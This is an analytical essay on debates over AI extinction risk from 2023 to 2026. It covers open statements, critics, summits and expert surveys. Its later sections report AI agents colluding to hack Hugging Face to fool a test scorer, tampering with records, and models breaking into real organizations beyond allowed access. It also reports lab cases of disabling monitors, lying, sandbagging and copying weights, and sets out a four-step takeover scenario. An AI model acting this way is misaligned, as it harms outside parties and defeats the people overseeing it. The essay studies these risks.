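On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell, AI professors from Chinese universities and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, but no leader of Meta signed.

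Unlike the pause letter, the statement did not call for a particular law or action. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers said that they wanted to "open up discussion" and that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. A signatory could sign while thinking extinction very unlikely, just as governments prepare for nuclear wars they don't expect. The wording was still a large change from the 2015 open letter, which mentioned only "potential pitfalls". Eric Horvitz, who had reported the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism" about loss of control, signed the statement.

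The company heads kept building the systems they were warning about. Critics suspected them of trying to make their products sound powerful, or of encouraging regulations that smaller rivals couldn't afford. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had asked the US Senate to license the most capable models. These motives may have played a part, but they can't explain everything, because Altman had written much the same in February 2015, before he had an AI company to protect, and professors without products to sell also signed the statement.

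### LeCun's case for calm

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought his fellow prizewinners were wrong. According to Digital Trends, he told the BBC that machines would surpass human intelligence in years if not decades, but called the idea that they would escape control "preposterously ridiculous".

In a TIME interview from the same year, Yann LeCun said that language models had surprised him but that larger ones with more data would not reach human intelligence. He called them "an off-ramp" on the highway to truly intelligent machines. In a 2022 podcast, he had said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the things on it, because nobody bothers to write this down. ChatGPT's models could answer such questions within about a year.

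LeCun can be partly defended, because size and data alone may not have been enough. Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 improvements came increasingly from extra training after the initial stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. But the improved systems were still language models, and LeCun had advised people to look elsewhere. He still holds that view, and left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that works on models of the physical world.

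LeCun's view of safety didn't depend on that prediction. He compared AI to jet aircraft, which engineers tested before flying passengers across the Atlantic and made safe through decades of careful adjustment. He thought engineers could similarly build AI systems that had to satisfy certain fixed objectives, and that choosing these objectives would be somewhat like writing laws for people.

*TIME*'s editors added a note that thousands of passengers died while engineers were learning. Engineers could still build the next aircraft after those crashes, but they can't use the same method with superintelligence if Bostrom was right that its first serious failure could be the last. LeCun would answer that the early systems will be weak and that nobody will switch on a superintelligence without first testing its predecessors. Both positions are coherent, and which is right depends mostly on how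 suddenly abilities improve. The comparison with law is less reassuring, because clever people regularly find loopholes, as the boat-racing program did.

LeCun also argued that intelligence has nothing to do with a wish to dominate. He said evolution gave that wish to social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans are smart and have no desire to rule anyone. This is a good reply to Vinge's argument about the locked house, but it doesn't answer Hinton's argument that a system would seek control because control is useful. Orangutans are also an awkward example because they are critically endangered, largely because people wanted their forest land, which didn't require any wish to dominate them.

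### The case for going faster

A week after the Center for AI Safety's statement, Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm had invested in many AI companies, published "Why AI Will Save the World". He expected AI to give every child an endlessly patient tutor and to help every scientist and doctor. He called the fear that it would kill people a "category error", arguing that a program is not alive and wants nothing. Arthur Samuel had told Wiener much the same in 1960. But a program does not have to be alive to pursue the wrong goal, as the boat-racing program showed.

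Andreessen's better objection was that people who predicted catastrophe hadn't said what evidence would prove them wrong. That was largely true in 2023, although researchers have since found ways to test parts of the argument. He also said, correctly, that some of those calling for regulation stood to profit from it, though his own firm would benefit financially if AI were left unregulated.

That October, he wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". An online movement called effective accelerationism had been making similar arguments since 2022. Yudkowsky had felt the same urgency at 17, when he wrote about the 150,000 people who die every day.

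The argument about lives deserves to be taken seriously, and a rough calculation shows what it depends on. About 55 million people die each year at that rate. Suppose a one-year delay to AI means that a tenth of them, 5.5 million, die when they could have lived. If the delay also lowers the chance of human extinction by $q$, it saves more of the world's 8 billion people than it costs when

$$q\times 8\times 10^{9}>5.5\times 10^{6},\quad\text{so}\quad q>0.07\%$$

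Whether someone should accept a delay therefore depends on whether they believe it would make AI even slightly safer. Andreessen believed a delay would achieve nothing because China would carry on, and he thought the greatest risk was that China would win.

Some people also expressed both optimism and alarm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the extinction statement in 2023. In October 2024 he published an essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", predicting that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

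### From Bletchley to Paris

Governments took up the warnings quickly. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They named problems of control among the risks and asked for the assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain and the United States also announced institutes to test new models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks.

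The third meeting, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the declaration didn't adequately address national security, so refusing to sign didn't necessarily mean rejecting safety. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

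Elections explain some of this shift. Between the first summit and the third, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden and revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests, and Keir Starmer replaced Sunak. Macron was in office for both meetings. Governments also had more money at stake by 2025, and fear of falling behind was pushing them to invest.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

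Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They mean the title literally, as long as the builders use methods and understanding anything like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers grow a modern AI system instead of designing it. Nobody can read a trained network's weights well enough to tell what the system is aiming at, and good scores in training don't prove that it has the intended aim. Evolution shaped people to like sweet food because it contains energy, but people then invented sucralose, which is very sweet and supplies almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to end up with similarly strange preferences that its makers never intended. They think very few of these preferences would be best satisfied by keeping billions of people alive. The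 rest of the argument is close to Bostrom's, except that they are sure people would lose.

They want an international treaty to stop development. The treaty would put computing power under supervision, perhaps including any group of more than eight of the best 2024 chips, and governments would have to be ready to destroy a data center that broke the rules.

Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, praised the book as clear and compelling. The blogger Scott Alexander broadly sympathized but thought its fictional account of a takeover relied on a needlessly dramatic breakthrough. Clara Collier, reviewing it for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the argument depends on a sudden leap from machines too weak to threaten anyone to one too strong to stop, an assumption she said the book hardly defends. In *The Atlantic*, Adam Becker argued that warnings like this help AI companies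 by exaggerating what their products can do.

The philosopher William MacAskill pointed out that developers, unlike evolution, can test a system in invented situations and retrain it. He added that slightly wrong goals need not lead to a takeover. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that partly supports both sides. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. Its training had left it with the wrong goal, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but the researchers discovered this with a simple, harmless test. A superintelligence might recognize such a test and behave as the testers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares's book makes a good case that nobody should count on getting the goals right, but not that everyone would almost certainly die.

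### The call for a prohibition, October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is much shorter than its pause letter. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

*Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (AFP, 2025) reports more than 700 signatories that day. The group was more varied than in 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and Russell beside Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and an adviser to the pope. Members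 of the public could sign later, and the institute's pages have shown totals of 71,390 and 134,015, presumably from different dates.

The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign the letter, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*, although Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, did. The leaders of three of those companies had said in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A prohibition would have stopped work on superintelligence, which several of them had openly made their goal.

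thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the proposal between the two earlier texts, since it is more demanding than a statement of priorities but leaves ordinary AI work alone. Russell went further and said that it wasn't really a ban, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is hard to square with the word "prohibition". The conditions are also vague. Nobody specified how many scientists make a broad consensus, and with LeCun and Hinton so far apart, one could take decades. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was careless about the public's view as well. He said that 95 percent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence, when the institute's poll had found that 5 percent supported unregulated development as it stood. His figure counts everyone who was unsure as an opponent.

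### What specialists agreed on at the start of 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. Bengio led the report, and some of the people who worked on it didn't share his fears. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, argue that AI will spread slowly, as earlier technologies did.

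Bengio and colleagues trace concern about losing control of AI back to Turing, Wiener and Good. Their definition of loss of control includes cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. Loss of control requires a system that can undermine human control, tends to use that ability, and has the opportunity to do so.

On ability, they judged from evidence published before December 2025 that existing systems fell short but were getting closer. Programming agents could reliably finish some tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with under ten minutes a year earlier. That fits a longer trend in which the length of task doubled about every seven months:

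$$10\times 2^{12/7}\approx 33\ \text{minutes}$$

Some laboratory results were relevant to Andreessen's request for a testable hypothesis. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. Other models did worse than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after reading that high scores would restrict their release. One copied what it had been led to treat as its own weights to a new server. These results are fair evidence that models could do such things, but poor evidence of how often they would in ordinary use, because the researchers had built situations that invited this behavior. The models also failed at some basic tasks, such as reliably passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers, which a program would need to do to spread on its own.

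Some experts considered it plausible that AI would cause human extinction. Others thought that AI systems would never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behavior in time. Monitoring became harder to rely on during 2025 because models more often detected when they were being tested. Training models not to evade oversight reduced evasion, but sometimes taught them to evade it in ways that were harder to notice.

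An AI system also needs an opportunity to copy itself, which depends on the access people give it. A customer service chatbot has little opportunity, while an agent with access to cloud computing has much more. Bengio and colleagues warned that competition could push companies to give their systems such access before the safeguards were ready.

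## Incidents, resignations and calls to slow down in 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still had to rely mainly on forecasts and laboratory experiments to discuss loss of control. Researchers had designed many of those experiments to invite bad behavior. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test. OpenAI described the break-in as an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

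### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other company was Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well several of its models could hack. Each *agent*, a running copy of a model that works through a task on its own, had to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other.

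On 8 July an AI agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. Roughly 1,200 agents were soon using this improvised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. In less than a week the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

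Most of the attacking agents were looking for information about the automatic scorer so that they could fool it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had first assumed that they were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had worked out within hours how to produce any answer they needed. They had also read a paper about the test and believed that the scorer would disqualify agents that hadn't found the answer in the intended way. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then go looking for the surveillance footage. The scorer didn't make that check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

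OpenAI partly blamed the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and those made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and training had rewarded some earlier cheating. OpenAI illustrated the fault with its old boat-racing program, which had also scored points without doing what its designers wanted.

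Some agents did object. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to take part. Another wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems, and paused. It showed the kind of scruples that Thorstad inferred from GPT-4o's answer about tumors, but when a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the second agent carried on as if somebody with authority had given permission.

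OpenAI began stopping the test runs after a security alert on 19 July. People could still stop the agents, so this was not loss of control in the full sense, but for 11 days OpenAI hadn't realized there was anything to stop. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI didn't connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July. Wiener had warned in 1960 that an off switch is no use to an operator who doesn't know when to use it.

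OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand what was happening.

### How close was this to a takeover?

Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that a system with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and protect itself. Some of the OpenAI agents began collecting passwords and access because these might help the group, whatever tasks its members had. That is much better evidence for his argument than a thought experiment about a chess robot, but it supports only part of the argument, because the agents were trying to pass a test. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that the agents only rarely seemed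 motivated to deceive people. When they tampered with records of their own work, they were trying to mislead the scorer.

Cotra was more alarmed. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, she wrote, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, imagines how the rest might happen:

1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems meant to detect it.
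2. They draw newer and more capable models into the operation.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to those models, until they effectively run it.
4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same models, which could then seize power.

She thought agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. The "more than 50%" figure is an impression rather than a measurement. The sequence also requires agents to keep a common purpose long after a test has ended. The July agents gave some reason to worry that agents could do this, because a few deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others. But they were still working on the test, and Cotra agreed that they weren't trying very hard to be sneaky.

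The investigators' conclusions about motive are less certain than their counts of messages. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with more than a thousand extremely long records of the agents' work, so they had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. They covered only 7 to 13 July, although the attack on OpenAI's own network continued until the 19th. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free access to models worth an estimated $400,000. It also admitted considering that a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in.

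It is also unclear how much the incident reveals about AI in ordinary use. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it gives customers. When it later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That figure warrants some caution because OpenAI was testing its own product, but it suggests that the danger was greatest inside the company, where the strongest models had the weakest safeguards.

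### Anthropic's cases

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic later found a fourth case, and a search of some 481 million records turned up no others as serious. In all four cases, the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error gave it access.

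Anthropic at first regarded these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. The case that worried it most involved Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic also restarted the original task from partway through, with stronger hints that the target was real. The model then wrote more often that it might do harm, but its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable.

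Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue. Such bias is a problem for supervising AI by reading its reasoning. Anthropic also ran one of its new monitoring programs on the record of the incident. The program missed it because the model had talked about a simulation, which the program took to mean that nothing real was at stake.

The other cases were less clear-cut. An unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying the systems as real, but it continued in most of the reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company from the start, but treated it as part of the exercise because its name was similar to the fictional company's.

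Anthropic found no agents working together, no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. That is an improvement, although the newer models took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

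Other developers and testers had similar incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

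These cases show that capable models will sometimes harm real outsiders in pursuit of a narrow goal when nobody has set out to provoke them, and that developers may take days or months to notice. But all of the models were taking part in hacking tests, mostly with safeguards switched off, so the cases can't show how often an AI system would do such things while answering email or writing code for a customer. They also don't show that any model sought power for its own sake.

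### Warnings from inside the companies

A week after OpenAI's announcement, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

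Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. One commentator divided the number of signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and DeepMind. The figures are rough and don't measure the views of employees who didn't sign, but those who did were asking for the means to restrain their own work. Nate Soares thought the wording was much too soft. He wrote that officials would close a bridge if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or large.

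Pachocki soon went further. In a passage that Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes, he wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed "for much longer". (*Alignment* is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.)

On 8 September, two days after Sloan's post, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that those who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that the two companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Fortune (2026) ran a response from a reporter who called the announcement "another doomsday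 AI post" that left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

Coxon's accusation was narrower than the headlines suggested. As The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he did not call the companies' safety work fake. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to come under pressure to cut corners. Axios calls him a whistleblower, but he was making a prediction, based partly on the summer's incidents and partly on models that could detect when they were being tested.

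He had left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so it is hard to argue that he was trying to raise the company's value. He did still own part of OpenAI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and stayed in his job. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He considered present chatbots a low risk but worried about a superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves, a possibility Good had described in 1965.

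Hinton told the BBC that week that 10 percent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, who had written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei and others, gave no number but now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

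### How much is a 10 percent estimate worth?

Hinton himself told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and he had said on CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. LeCun calls these numbers gut feelings. They are also hard to compare, because Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent is for a catastrophe to civilization, which people could survive, while Hubinger was talking about human extinction by a certain date.

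A further difficulty is that experience can do little to correct them. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years at 10 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. If people are still here in 2036, the first will have given that result a probability of 90 percent and the second 99.9 percent. Someone who trusted them equally at the start should then trust the first person's estimate with a weight of

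$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.999}\approx 47\%$$

instead of 50. Ten years of survival would barely count against Hubinger, so nobody should treat his figure as though it came from a record of successful forecasts.

Hubinger's estimate is a guess, but it can justify caution even if it is inaccurate. If his figure is ten times too high, the risk is still 1 percent, far more than engineers would accept for a bridge. The estimate is also good evidence of what he believes, and he was in a position to know how far Anthropic had got with the problem. His admission that Anthropic had no plan is probably more useful than the estimate.

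### Proposals for a slower pace

Amodei responded on 12 September with the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He said that AI systems were starting to help build their successors, and that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He said the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This prediction is much more modest than extinction, and more useful because it can be checked within a year.

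The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, disputes the idea behind the first worry. He accepts that AI can now improve parts of itself, including the algorithms that train it, but he thinks people have confused this with a process that would keep improving itself without human direction. He compares this to chemists being able to make many of a cell's components but not a living cell. He may be right, but Amodei's worry about agents doesn't depend on it, because OpenAI's agents had done considerable damage with the abilities people had already given them.

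Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, describes Amodei's plan. Each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards, and governments would try to reach a wider agreement that included China and might set a "speed limit" on how fast AI could improve itself. Anderson Morris, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, notes that Amodei was not asking for a pause in training. Altman promised evaluators the same access, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

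If all three men thought slower would be safer, it may seem strange that they needed a plan. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that no company can afford to brake alone. Suppose a company scores the possible results like this:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 3 | 0 |
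| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, a company gets one more point by racing. If both race, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Evaluators inside each company could change this by making it obvious when someone breaks an agreement. A company that resumed racing would gain one point a month for perhaps a month, until its rivals noticed and raced too. It would then be two points worse off every month.

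However, OpenAI's pauses show that a company can slow down alone for a while. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. These pauses lasted only days or weeks, so they don't show that a company could hold back for the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

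Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. In a passage quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), Benton said that if his former colleagues quit, less conscientious people might replace them, and if they stayed, they might take part in enormous harm. Bengio answered on 8 October with an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Whether he is right depends on how much influence safety-minded employees have. Hubinger's public criticism had influence because he still worked at Anthropic. But a company may also find it easier to keep racing when it can point to a respected safety team.

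On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*, an idea of Pachocki's. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a text the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

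$$\left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Perplexity was at least a definite way to compare models, which the 2023 pause letter had lacked.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. That last objection looks serious after the July incident, because a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model by rewarding it for finished tasks, and OpenAI had found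 elaborate cheating becoming more common during that kind of training.

### "Hoax"

President Trump rejected the warnings in six social media posts on 14 September. In one, quoted in Gulf News' *‘I am the hoax buster’: Trump rejects AI danger warnings*, he called the fear that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax "even wilder" than global warming. In another he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He was slightly less dismissive when he spoke to a conference by phone that day. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax': President Trump Pushes Back Against AI Alarmism* quotes him as saying "we have to be a little bit careful" but that this didn't mean stopping an industry.

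Trump based his argument on China, saying "whoever wins AI wins," and offered no reason to think that AI would stay under control. Some of the people he was attacking partly agreed with his argument. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’: Anthropic CEO urges AI slowdown*, Amodei wrote that failing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He mentioned that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

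The argument about China is strong if the main danger is that a hostile government will use AI as a weapon, but much weaker if the main danger is loss of control, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it can't stop. Trump also said that the United States was "leading by a lot", and a country with a large lead can slow down with less risk.

He wrote that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to hinder AI, according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had published a warning about AI the day before. But Chen feared that foreign powers would use AI against China, so his article is little evidence that China's government shared Hubinger's worry.

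Others suspected the companies' motives. The investor Brad Gerstner complained of "scare tactics" that hid a political agenda. The AI Daily Brief lists complaints that the July letter would let big companies shape the rules, and that they were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. Amodei's plan partly supports the complaint about shaping the rules. He wanted the government to consider exempting AI companies from antitrust law so that they could agree on safety standards, but an agreement among market leaders to go slower could also protect them from competition. That is a reason to have outsiders write and enforce the standards. Still, the July break-in happened whatever the companies' motives, and Trump himself asked why companies would want rules that he thought would bankrupt them.

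The alarm also brought some political opponents together. Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, planned a joint event with Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon to argue for keeping AI under human control. Members of both parties supported an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu defended by arguing that people must be able to turn off any AI model or agent. In polls, most Americans favored slowing down, but the House was in recess until November, and The Straits Times reported little chance of quick action.

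Trump's language had changed somewhat by November, when he discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen. He said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese government said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither government put that in a written statement after the talks.

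## What surveys of AI researchers and other specialists show, 1972 to 2026

The specialists who warned about AI in autumn 2026 chose to speak up, so their views may not have been typical. Surveys also reach people who would never sign an open letter or resign in public. The oldest known survey about losing control of AI dates from 1972.

### Michie's 67 computer scientists

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to the field. One question was about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

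That is a surprisingly high level of concern for the year before the Lighthill report, when few specialists were writing about loss of control. Most of the 67 probably thought the danger was far away. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce the poll's estimates of when AI would reach the level of an adult human. They label the figures as percentages, but the figures add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 18 respondents (29 percent) expected such a machine within 20 years, 19 in about 50 years, and 25 later than that. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, remarked that almost three quarters of the respondents had still not been proved wrong 43 years later.

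Michie doesn't say how many people answered the takeover question or how the poll defined a takeover, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it isn't clear whether he ran the poll himself. Some respondents may have been thinking of something less dramatic than a machine rebellion. In the same article, Michie described a working party's worry that city dwellers would come to depend for police, banking and sewage on computer networks that nobody fully understood or controlled. Most of the scientists also expected intelligent machines to enrich human intellectual and cultural life, so many of those who saw a substantial risk must have been hopeful too.

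### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Over the next three decades, specialists seem to have become less hopeful about progress. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, 123 people answered a question about when machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said more than 50 years and another 41 percent said never. The comparison with 1972 is rough because the wording was stricter in 2006 and the audience included graduate students and a few theorists.

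In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom tried to improve on earlier surveys. They invited 549 people from four groups and got 170 replies. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower standard than later surveys used. They asked when there would be an even chance of such a machine existing, and how likely it was to be good or bad for humanity in the long run.

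| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median date for an even chance | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 35% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 21% |

Müller and Bostrom summarized the last column as a chance of about one in three. But 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that one or both of them had organized or hosted, and these people were much more worried than the rest. The average in the other two groups was about one in five.

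The most cited authors gave an average chance of 8 percent to an "existential catastrophe", only about four years after the AAAI panel had reported overall skepticism about loss of control. With just 29 replies, though, a few very worried people could account for much of that average. Some respondents were dismissive of the subject. The British computer scientist Stephen Muggleton, in a comment reproduced in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*, wrote that the fear of AI was "largely driven by sales of books and films".

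### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, has asked nearly the same questions four times, so its surveys are the best evidence of how specialists' views have changed. Grace and her colleagues try to contact everyone who has recently published in leading AI venues. They drew names from two conferences in 2022 and added four more venues in 2023.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, of which it kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

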